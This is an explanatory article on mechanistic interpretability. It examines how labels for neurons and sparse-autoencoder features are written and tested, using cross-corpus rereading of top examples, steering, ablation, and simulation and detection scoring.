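# Testing the labels of neurons and sparse-autoencoder features: cases where steering and held-out activations overturned them

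## What a feature label says and how it is made

A feature label is a short description, such as "Arabic script" or "days of the week", that researchers attach to a small part of a neural network. Labelling is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network computes its output. Researchers usually choose a label by reading the texts on which the part is most active. The label is therefore a hypothesis based on a small, unrepresentative sample, and even a three-word label can contain several separate claims. In many published cases, the label failed when someone tested the part on other text or changed its value while the network ran.

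### Neurons and superposition

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. This running list is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

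$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that layer's attention adds its output. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), which contains the neurons, processes each token separately. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a simple function such as a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that token. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the sum of everything added so far. A researcher can therefore subtract one contribution, or add an extra one, and run the rest of the model.

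A neuron is easiest to name when it is monosemantic, meaning it stands for one concept. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal example, a neuron that activates strongly on the word "blue", stays close to zero elsewhere, and shifts the model's output toward or away from blue things when someone changes its value. Few real neurons are this specific. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that single neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons, and in 2020 Geva and colleagues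 counted 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space holds only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap once the concepts outnumber the dimensions, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions, represented by arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of the current state with the red arrow measures how much red is present. Pure red gives 1, while pure green or pure blue gives −1/2, which a ReLU turns into 0. The readings are therefore correct when only one colour is present, but when red and green are present together, the reading for red drops to 1/2. Superposition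 works for sparse concepts, those absent from most texts, because they rarely occur together. The drawback is that each of the two neurons in the example helps represent more than one colour.

Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), trained small ReLU networks and found such arrangements, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons, but they thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks. A neuron with several meanings also does not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues' counterexample has one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly after A and otherwise gives three tokens equal probability, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always gives two tokens equal probability, and the loss is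 ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings, although nothing here overlaps. Barez and colleagues accordingly still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. For labelling, the cause matters less than the result, which is that a phrase can fit half of what a neuron responds to and miss the rest.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions that cut across neurons, researchers can look for the directions instead. Their main tool since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much smaller network that someone trains on the activations of the first. Let $x$ be the vector of activations on one token. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder computes one number for each entry $i$ of a large dictionary:

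$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

$W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. The numbers $f_i(x)$ form the sparse code: nearly all of them are zero on any given token. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the code,

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$, a vector of length one, is the decoder direction of entry $i$. One dictionary entry, with its activation $f_i$ and its direction $d_i$, is an SAE feature. Training lowers a loss with two terms:

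$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The other term penalizes the total activation, with a weight set by the constant $\lambda$, so the network learns to represent each token with a few entries. Fixing the length of $d_i$ prevents training from lowering this penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

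Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They mostly analyzed an SAE with 4,096 features, which reconstructs the activations only approximately. When they replaced the real activations with its output, the model kept 79% of the benefit its MLP layer provides. Later SAEs mostly take their input from the residual stream of larger models. A study of labels today may use 16,000 to 65,000 features from one layer.

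An SAE is trained only on activations, and its loss does not include the language model's output. Bricken and colleagues concede that its features could in principle reflect patterns in the training text that the model doesn't use. A clean feature therefore does not guarantee a clean effect on the output, but that effect is useful as a check because the SAE was not trained to fit it.

### How researchers write a label

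From here on, "unit" means a neuron, an SAE feature or any other direction in activation space that carries a label. The classic procedure for labeling a unit has few steps.

1. Run the model over a large corpus and record the unit's activation on every token.
2. Sort by activation and keep the ten or twenty highest cases, each with the words around it. These are the top-activating examples.
3. Read them and look for what they have in common.
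4. Write that down as a phrase.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, worked with labels of this kind for a small Qwen model: "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "humans creating art". They describe the standard protocol as these steps plus one run in which the researcher amplifies or suppresses the unit at a typical strength and reads what the model writes.

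Sorting passages by activation is the weak point, because the top twenty out of billions of tokens come from the extreme end of the unit's range. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic there and show their other meanings only at lower activations. They therefore divided each unit's range into eleven equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. One of the team then scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could form no hypothesis about it. The median interval of a feature scored 12, on a scale where he regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The sample is small and the scorer was an author, but blinding reduces the risk of bias, and a gap that large is hard to attribute to personal judgment.

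Reading passages by hand is too slow to label a whole model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (May 2023) had GPT-4 write the labels instead. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a label, such as "the main thing this neuron does is find phrases related to community" (InfoQ, 2023). OpenAI released GPT-4's labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model, with an announcement of the same title, which acknowledged that people still wrote better labels. Asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and letting it revise the label improved the results. To grade a label, a language model predicts the unit's activations from the label alone, though this method has its own problems.

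Bricken and colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude in the same way, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen find that essentially all work on SAEs today uses this method. In current terms, an explainer proposes a label from one set of examples, and an evaluator tests it on held-out activations, which come from text that wasn't used to write the label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) calls the explainer's proposal "a candidate account, not an assumed optimum", a description that also fits labels written by people.

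### The claims inside one label

Someone who labels a unit "Arabic script" may mean that it fires only on Arabic script (specificity), that it fires on all Arabic script (sensitivity), that it has no second meaning, or that it moves the model's output toward Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature with this label. Although the label is a good one, some of these claims fit the feature much better than others.

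Whether the feature fires "only" on Arabic script depends on how much activation counts as firing, and labels almost never include a threshold. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Where the feature is barely active, 25% of the tokens are Arabic script, and where its activation exceeds 5, 98% are.

Sensitivity is weaker. In a random sample, the feature did not fire on five occurrences of the Arabic prefix for "the", and another Arabic feature was active on exactly those tokens. When a character spans several tokens, the labelled feature usually fires only on the last one. Across 40 million tokens, its activation correlated at 0.74 with a simple numerical measure of how Arabic a token is.

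Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, combine these two claims by saying that a unit labeled E should be active on all and only the texts that E refers to. For the label "years between 2000 and 2003", inactivity on "2001" is one kind of error, and activity on "pizza" is the other. English speakers disagree about whether "between" includes 2000 and 2003 themselves, so someone has to settle what a label means before testing it.

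A unit can fail on specificity without having a second meaning if its stray activations are scattered noise. A second meaning is a second coherent group of texts, like the Korean among the citations. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) measures this by dividing a neuron's response to its strongest concept by the sum of its responses to all concepts, and counts the neuron as monosemantic if the ratio exceeds 0.999. This requires a complete list of the concepts, which exists for a toy model but not for a real one. In real models, the number of meanings also depends on how broadly the concepts are defined. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species. The paper does not give a formal definition for that reason.

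The claim about output needs different evidence. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting the Arabic tokens that followed. In a one-layer model like theirs, the path from a feature to the output is short and nearly linear, so a feature's response and its effect are more likely to agree than in a model with dozens of layers.

Researchers disagree about which of these properties the word "monosemantic" refers to. The 2026 paper *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* collects five criteria in current use: the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects a particular concept, a short description covers its behaviour, it plays a single causal role, or it cannot be split into smaller components. A unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others. For example, one feature in the 512-entry dictionary of Bricken and colleagues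 appears to fire on every token of base64 strings (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits), so it has a coherent set of inputs, good detection and a short description. But in the 4,096-entry dictionary it splits into three features, one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits and one for strings that encode readable text. The split between letters and digits affects the output because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so after a single digit the model can rule out another.

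*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that only two of the criteria define monosemanticity: the unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. It treats the other criteria either as inconclusive evidence or as descriptions of what makes a unit convenient for human readers. By this standard, the broad base64 feature is acceptable to someone who asks whether the model recognises base64 at all, but inadequate for someone who wants to predict the model's next token. Barez and colleagues also build causation into their definition, and call a neuron polysemantic only if interventions on it influence behaviour tied to both concepts. If they are right, reading the texts that activate a unit cannot establish that it is monosemantic, however many are read.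 Much of the literature uses "monosemantic" more loosely, for a unit whose activating texts look alike.

### Ablation, steering and activation patching

Three interventions supply the causal evidence. One is ablation, which removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average value. Setting an SAE feature to zero means subtracting $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activations. If the model then gets worse at something, it was relying on the unit to do that, at least on the texts tested.

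Steering adds a multiple of the unit's direction to the model's activations while it writes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen give the usual form,

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + c\,\hat{w}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at a token, $\hat{w}$ is the unit's decoder direction scaled to length one, and $c$ is the steering coefficient. A positive $c$ amplifies the unit and a negative one suppresses it. The size of $c$ means little without the size of $h$. In their Qwen model the residual stream at the steered layer has an average length of about 1,577, and they used coefficients up to 1,000; in a Llama model the length is 35, and they stopped at 10.

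Activation patching, or interchange intervention, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The year after Y is". The researcher runs the model on a source text, where Y is, say, 2001, and records the unit's activation. The researcher then runs the model on a base text, where Y is 2023, and replaces only that unit's activation with the recorded value. If the unit carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2002. Unlike a large steering coefficient, the patched value is one the unit takes on real text.

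### One unit, three labels

A unit's twenty top-activating examples might all come from recipes, with the activation peaking on the number in phrases such as "bake for 25 minutes", "add 200 grams of flour" and "heat the oven to 180 degrees". The labels "recipes", "measured quantities" and "a unit of measurement comes next" would each fit all twenty examples.

A researcher can test the label "recipes" with new text alone, using cooking instructions without numbers and sentences such as "the train left 25 minutes late". If the unit is inactive on the cooking instructions and active on the train sentence, the label is wrong, and recipes only happened to be at the top of the list of top-activating texts.

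The other two labels, "measured quantities" and "a unit of measurement comes next", are harder to separate by reading, because a unit of measurement usually follows a measured quantity. Activity on the numbers in a table column headed "Weight in grams", where nothing follows each quantity, would favour "measured quantities". But even a unit that fires only before "grams" and "minutes" may not make those words more likely. To find out, the researcher ablates it on "bake for 25" and checks whether "minutes" becomes less likely, then steers with it in a sentence that contains no number and checks whether words for units of measurement become more likely. If both happen, the unit may need two labels, "measured quantities" for what it responds to and "a unit of measurement comes next" for its effect on the output.

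## Reading the top examples again on different text

The easiest way to check a label is to read the top examples again on a different corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) did this with BERT, a language model from 2018 that converts a text into vectors instead of continuing it. The paper's main example is neuron 221 in the last layer. On questions from the website Quora, the texts that activated it most included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song meanings" would be a natural label. On Wikipedia passages, the top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In novels, the top sentences described characters handling objects, such as pulling a document out of a briefcase or taking a walkie-talkie out of a coat.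 Each list suggests a clear label that does not fit the other two.

### How often a list shows a pattern

To find out how common such cases are, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT-base without training it further. BERT places a special token before every text, and they represented each sentence by the last layer's vector at that token, a list of 768 numbers. A "neuron" in their study is one of these numbers, so it is a coordinate of the model's running state rather than an MLP neuron. They also drew random directions, which mix all 768 numbers, and computed each direction's activation as its dot product with the sentence vector.

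For each neuron or random direction, they took the ten sentences with the highest activation in a corpus. They also made lists of ten random sentences. Two annotators read each list and noted any property that at least three of the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. The annotators knew which corpus a list came from, but not whether its sentences were chosen using a neuron, using a random direction or at random. The table shows the number of lists in which both annotators found a pattern.

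| Corpus | Sentences | Neurons | Random directions | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 9 |
| Wikipedia, random subset | 203,736 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
| Novels | 198,085 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 624,712 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 27 of 33 (82%) | 4 of 29 (14%) |

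The patterns in the neuron lists also covered more of the ten sentences, 6.8 on average against 5.1 for the patterns in random sentences. The two annotators disagreed about 8% of the neuron lists and 38% of the random ones. So the annotators were mostly seeing real patterns, but these changed with the corpus, and a neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

That average probably comes from very few neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe their sample as 25 neurons, but the counts for the separate corpora also add up to 25, so each of the 25 appears to be one list from one corpus. If so, at most five neurons had a list from all four corpora.

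The result for random directions undermines the usual way of labelling more. A random direction has no special role in BERT, because training did not single it out, which is also why random directions serve as a control for steering. If its top sentences look as coherent as a neuron's, then coherence is no evidence that a unit has a special role in the model. It shows only that the sentences scoring highest along a direction tend to resemble one another. The samples are too small to exclude a moderate difference between neurons and random directions. Reading can also distinguish kinds of units when the examples cover the whole range of activation, as in the blind scoring by Bricken and colleagues, where SAE features scored far higher than neurons.

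### Why the lists look coherent

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect to three causes: the corpora occupy separate regions of the vector space, similar sentences cluster together, and annotators read too much into the examples. To see how the first two work together, suppose that a sentence vector has two numbers instead of 768, and that the neuron is the first of them. The second number is 5 for all Quora questions and −5 for sentences from novels.

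| Corpus | Topic | Sentence vector | Activation of the neuron (1, 0) | Activation of the direction (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | song meanings | (3, 5) | 3 | 2.2 |
| Quora | school maths | (1, 5) | 1 | 3.4 |
| Quora | job advice | (−1, 5) | −1 | 4.6 |
| Novels | handling objects | (3, −5) | 3 | −5.8 |
| Novels | quoted speech | (1, −5) | 1 | −4.6 |
| Novels | flirtation | (−1, −5) | −1 | −3.4 |

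The neuron's top list is song questions on Quora and people handling objects in novels. Both groups have an activation of 3, but they are 10 units apart in the space, while song questions and school maths are only 2 apart. The two groups differ in the second number, which doesn't affect the neuron's activation. The last column shows an arbitrary direction, and its top lists are just as tidy, with job advice on Quora and flirtation in novels. Sentences on one topic lie close together, so whichever topic is at the edge of a corpus fills the list.

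There is good evidence that real corpora are separated in this way. A linear classifier matched most sentences to the correct one of the four corpora using their sentence vectors, and a two-dimensional map of the vectors showed four distinct clusters.

The evidence for clustering comes from a measure that Bolukbasi and colleagues call the locality score. For each list they collected the dot products between every top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the full space, and then the dot products among the top sentences themselves. They made a histogram of each collection and divided the area that the two histograms share by the area that they cover together. With $a_i$ and $b_i$ as the heights of the two histograms in bin $i$, the score is

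$$L = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)}$$

The score is 1 if the histograms are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. A high score means that the top sentences are about as close to one another as they are to their nearest neighbours, as they would be if the list came from one cluster. Lists with a pattern scored 0.026 on average and lists without one scored 0.010, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0004). Within single corpora, the difference was significant for Quora and the novels but not for either Wikipedia corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns arise primarily from local clustering. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the scores support, since both averages are close to zero, but the scores do show that clustering and patterns are associated.

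A few odd sentences did not cause the whole effect. The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest, and then the furthest 10%. Such outliers were common among the top examples on Quora, where the furthest 1% of questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, full of nested quotation marks, was among the top ten for 56 different neurons.

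The remaining cause is the annotators. One of the six found 23 patterns for 40 directions, and another found 40 patterns for 25 directions. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people saw several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and had to pick out the intruder. This task guards against imagined patterns, which are of little help in finding it. People chose correctly 65% of the time on average across 56 SAE features.

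### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model might store a concept. A global concept has a direction that works everywhere, so moving along it from any starting point makes sentences about maths, for example, more common. A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but one that is meaningful only in the region that one corpus occupies. A local concept is a cluster with no direction. In the numerical example, "song meanings" is at best a dataset-level concept, because moving to the right leads to song questions when starting from elsewhere in Quora but never when starting from a novel.

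To look for the first two kinds, they used the frequency of single tokens as a stand-in for concepts. They sorted the sentences of a corpus by a neuron's activation, split the sorted list into five equal groups and counted a token in each group. If the count only rose or only fell from the first group to the last, they called the neuron-token pair monotonic. They did this for the 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in every corpus.

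| Corpora in which the pair is monotonic | Share of neuron-token pairs |
|---|---|
| One given corpus | 22.7% to 29.6% |
| Two given corpora | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Three given corpora | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Of the 120 possible orderings of five groups, 2 are monotonic, so chance alone would produce a monotonic trend 1.7% of the time. Within one corpus, neurons follow token frequencies far more often than that, which is good evidence that some directions are meaningful at least at the level of the dataset. But only about one in fourteen of these trends holds in all four corpora.

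The 1.9% for all four is far above chance, because the chance figure of 1.7% applies to a single corpus. For four corpora at once, it is 1/60 to the fourth power, roughly one in 13 million. A stricter comparison takes the observed rates in each corpus and assumes that the trends are unrelated. About 0.06% of pairs would then move in the same direction in all four, but 1.6% do. Global directions therefore exist in BERT, though they are a small minority.

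The tokens with the most such trends are the double quotation mark (125 of the 768 neurons), "can" (120) and "is" (99). "She" also ranks high, with 70. This suggests that grammar and manner of writing carry over between corpora more than topic does. But the selection of tokens also favors this result, because a word that occurs 100 times in both Quora questions and novels is likely to be common.

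Reading top examples is also a poor way to find global concepts when they exist. A sentence usually involves several concepts, so the top ten may share one that has nothing to do with the direction. A direction may also combine several concepts. If it combined ten, the list could contain one sentence for each and show no pattern, so an incoherent list is weak evidence that a direction is meaningless.

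Bolukbasi and colleagues studied only one model and recorded one vector per sentence, nearly always from the last layer, with an informal look at layers 2 and 7. An MLP neuron is more plausibly a natural unit than the final-state coordinates they examined, and a modern study would record activations on every token. They also did not intervene on the model, so their results concern what neuron 221 responds to and leave open whether it affects BERT's behavior. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) used a different method on BERT and also found that single neurons do not represent clear-cut units such as words.

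### Moving sparse-autoencoder features to another corpus

Labels should transfer to new text better for SAE features than for BERT's coordinates, since SAEs are meant to find directions with one meaning. But an SAE feature's label can depend on the corpus used to train the SAE as well as the text used to find the top examples.

Some features stop firing when the text changes. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran a 131,000-feature SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public collection of web text. In passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the features never activated. With passages of 1,024 tokens, that share fell to 5%. On the Pile, a mixed collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated. A 16,000-feature SAE for the same model had fewer rarely active features, so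 Paulo and colleagues infer that larger dictionaries contain more features specific to a dataset.

The features that did fire were about as easy to label on one corpus as on the other. When a language model had to decide from a label whether a text would activate the feature, the median score was 0.74 on RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 on the Pile. But Paulo and colleagues wrote new labels for each corpus, so these scores don't measure whether a label written for one corpus also fits the other. Neuron 221 would probably pass the same test, with the label "song meanings" on Quora and "events with dates" on Wikipedia.

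Labels that have to cover a wider range of text often turn out too narrow. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64 for labels of features in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. The texts that a label picks out usually activate the feature, but the label misses about a third of the texts that do. The top examples come from one or a few languages, and the label leaves out weaker activations in others. A label can also be too broad. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), one feature is most active on the English words "living room" and does not fire on French, so a label that named only the concept would fail on a French corpus. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature publicly labeled "web development instructions" that was inactive on texts written to fit the label but responded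 to the programming language Dart.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered. They didn't read top examples. Instead, they searched an SAE for the chat version of Gemma 2 for single features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a standard dataset of passages with questions about them. The best features were right about 80% of the time. Heindrich and colleagues then tried the same features on four other datasets:

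- On questions in the style of SQuAD from another source, a few of the features matched a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the whole residual stream.
- Several features did well on equations, some of which contained an undefined variable, although results were considerably worse at an earlier layer.
- A few did well on questions about the age of a named person, who might or might not be a celebrity.
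- On yes/no questions about a passage, performance was poor.

At the earlier layer, the SAE did contain good features for the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had found different ones. A feature labelled "answerable question" based on SQuAD would often stand for what Bolukbasi and colleagues call a dataset-level concept. The linear probe also transferred unevenly, reaching about 90% on SQuAD but doing badly on the celebrity questions.

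Some features do keep their meaning on different text. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looked for features that distinguish machine-written from human text. Two features in layer 16, the most useful for comparison with BERT, worked across subject areas and across the models that had written the text, while others worked for only one area or one model. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested a label directly by reading top examples again on different text. It used a dataset of answers drawn from documents to label a feature of Llama 3.1 8B as related to hallucination, meaning claims that a model makes up. The feature's top examples in 10,000 ordinary chatbot conversations fitted the same label. However, this is only one feature, and nothing indicates that the readers were blind to the label.

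### When the dictionary itself depends on the corpus

The studies above keep the SAE fixed and change the text, whereas Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, changed the text used to train the SAE. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained on 400 million tokens from the Pile and the other on 400 million tokens from chatbot conversations. Each SAE's reconstructions explained about 81% of the variance in activations on the kind of text it was trained on and about 75% on the other kind.

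The features differed too. Kissane and colleagues computed a "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, and looked for the features that contributed most to it. In the SAE trained on conversations, the top two fired at the end of harmful requests. In the SAE trained on the Pile, the top feature often fired at the end of the assistant's answers, and the next one fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to rebuild the refusal direction better than a single feature of the conversation SAE did. The corpus mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations, before chat training, captured the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile.

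Two SAEs can differ even when they are trained on the same text. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, and found that two SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30% of them. Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE per corpus and model, so their results don't show how much individual features would vary between seeds. A seed effect is a less likely explanation for their overall result, because the conversation data did better with both versions of the model.

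*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) also reports that labels for medical features get higher automated scores when the SAE is trained only on medical text than when it is a general SAE. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) keeps the general SAE and trains a supplementary one for each subject area, which finds concepts the general one may have missed. So if a concept is missing from the labels, the SAE may have failed to learn it even though the model represents it.

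Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a geometric account that resembles the separate regions in BERT. They take the directions in which a model's activations are largest on a corpus and call the space they span the active subspace. On new text, such as financial filings or web pages from after the model's training, this subspace rotates away from the one that the dictionary covers. With $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ as the projections onto the two subspaces, they measure the gap as

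$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}} \rVert_F$$

and prove that a larger gap forces a larger loss when someone projects the new activations onto the dictionary's subspace. In one test they kept three features of a GPT-2 dictionary and their activations exactly as they were, and changed only the decoder directions to suit the new text. On a prompt where the model predicts "American", the original directions favoured unrelated words over words for nationalities, with a score of −0.55. The adjusted ones favoured nationalities, with a score of +1.39. A feature can thus respond to the same texts as before while its decoder direction gives a misleading picture of what it contributes. Rotation is only part of the explanation, though. When Lim and colleagues closed the gap completely by rotating the dictionary and did nothing else, removing the top features had less effect on the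 model's predictions than with the original dictionary. They had to refit the individual directions as well.

### Choosing the corpora

A sensible second reading starts with text similar to the SAE's training data, in passages of similar length. If the feature doesn't activate even there, the problem may lie in the set-up. The next corpora should come from different sources. Agreement between two samples of Wikipedia is weak evidence for a label, and the two Wikipedia corpora in the BERT study shared more token trends than any other pair. For the label "measured quantities", a researcher might use cookbooks, laboratory protocols, sports reports and a corpus in another language. If the label will be used on a particular kind of text, such as medical records, the test should also include that text. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), on medical search, aims to score its descriptions on five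 unseen corpora.

Including text where the concept should be rare also helps. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) compares each feature's activity on target and contrast corpora, because many features active on specialist text respond only to punctuation, formatting or general phrasing.

Each corpus should have its own list of top examples. In the BERT study, the activations of the top ten sentences overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two corpora. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus scored higher than every top sentence from the other, so a combined top ten would have contained sentences from only one corpus. Mixing in lists from random sentences and random directions without telling the reader shows how easily that reader finds patterns.

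If the labeled concept is common in the new corpus but the top examples are unrelated to it, the label needs at least a restriction, such as "song meanings, in Quora questions". If the concept is rare there, the top examples will show something else whatever the unit represents, so it is worth searching each corpus for the concept before running the model.

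## Predicting activations on held-out text

A label that fits the top examples from several corpora still depends on a reader who was looking for a pattern. In a stricter test, someone who knows the label but not the activations predicts where the unit will be active on new text, and the score measures how accurate the predictions are. Language models now make most of these predictions.

Predictions from a label can be wrong in two ways, which are measured by the standard metrics of precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted activations that occur, and it falls if the unit is inactive on part of its concept. Recall is the share of actual activations that were predicted from the label, and it falls if the unit has a second meaning that the label leaves out.

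### Simulation scoring

The first widely used score came with GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and showed GPT-4 the 20 texts on which a neuron was most active, as Atkinson and Feucht recount in *Automated Interpretability* (2024), a set of course notes. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received only the label and a text, and guessed the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the guesses $s_t$ and the true activations $a_t$ over all tokens $t$:

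$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \,\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

A perfect simulation scores 1, and guesses unrelated to the activations score about 0. Bills and colleagues also replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2's output changed. That test takes far more compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

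The score depends heavily on which texts are used. A neuron is rarely active on random text, so a small random sample contains few activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which mixes texts containing the neuron's highest activations with random ones. This score averaged only 0.147 in layer 10. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and highlighted more than 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8.

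A label can get such a high score even if it is too broad. According to the paper's list of contributions, Leo Gao discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that the labels were too broad. Suppose a neuron is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but its label is "the word 'stop'". A test uses ten texts with 640 tokens in total. Five contain "don't stop" once each, and the other five are random texts without the word "stop". The simulator marks "stop" wherever it occurs and gets a correlation of 1. If each random text had contained "stop" once in another phrase, half of the simulator's positive predictions would have been wrong, but the correlation would still have been 0.70.

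Huang and colleagues make the same point with a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about every "2001", but the score can reveal this only if a test text contains that year. The top-and-random test used five random texts. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

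or about one in 200. Simulation scoring is thus good at detecting a label that misses the neuron's strongest activations and poor at detecting one that covers too much.

### Detection and fuzzing

Most SAE features are inactive on almost all text, so predicting whether a feature is active matters more than predicting how strongly. Paulo and colleagues therefore treated a label as a classifier that should separate activating from non-activating text. They introduced several scores based on this idea, two of which became standard.

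In detection, a language model reads the label and a short passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the passage has markers around certain tokens, and the model decides whether those are the tokens on which the feature is active. Both are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B costs about $590 for detection and $680 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper of two simulation methods. The research group EleutherAI put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

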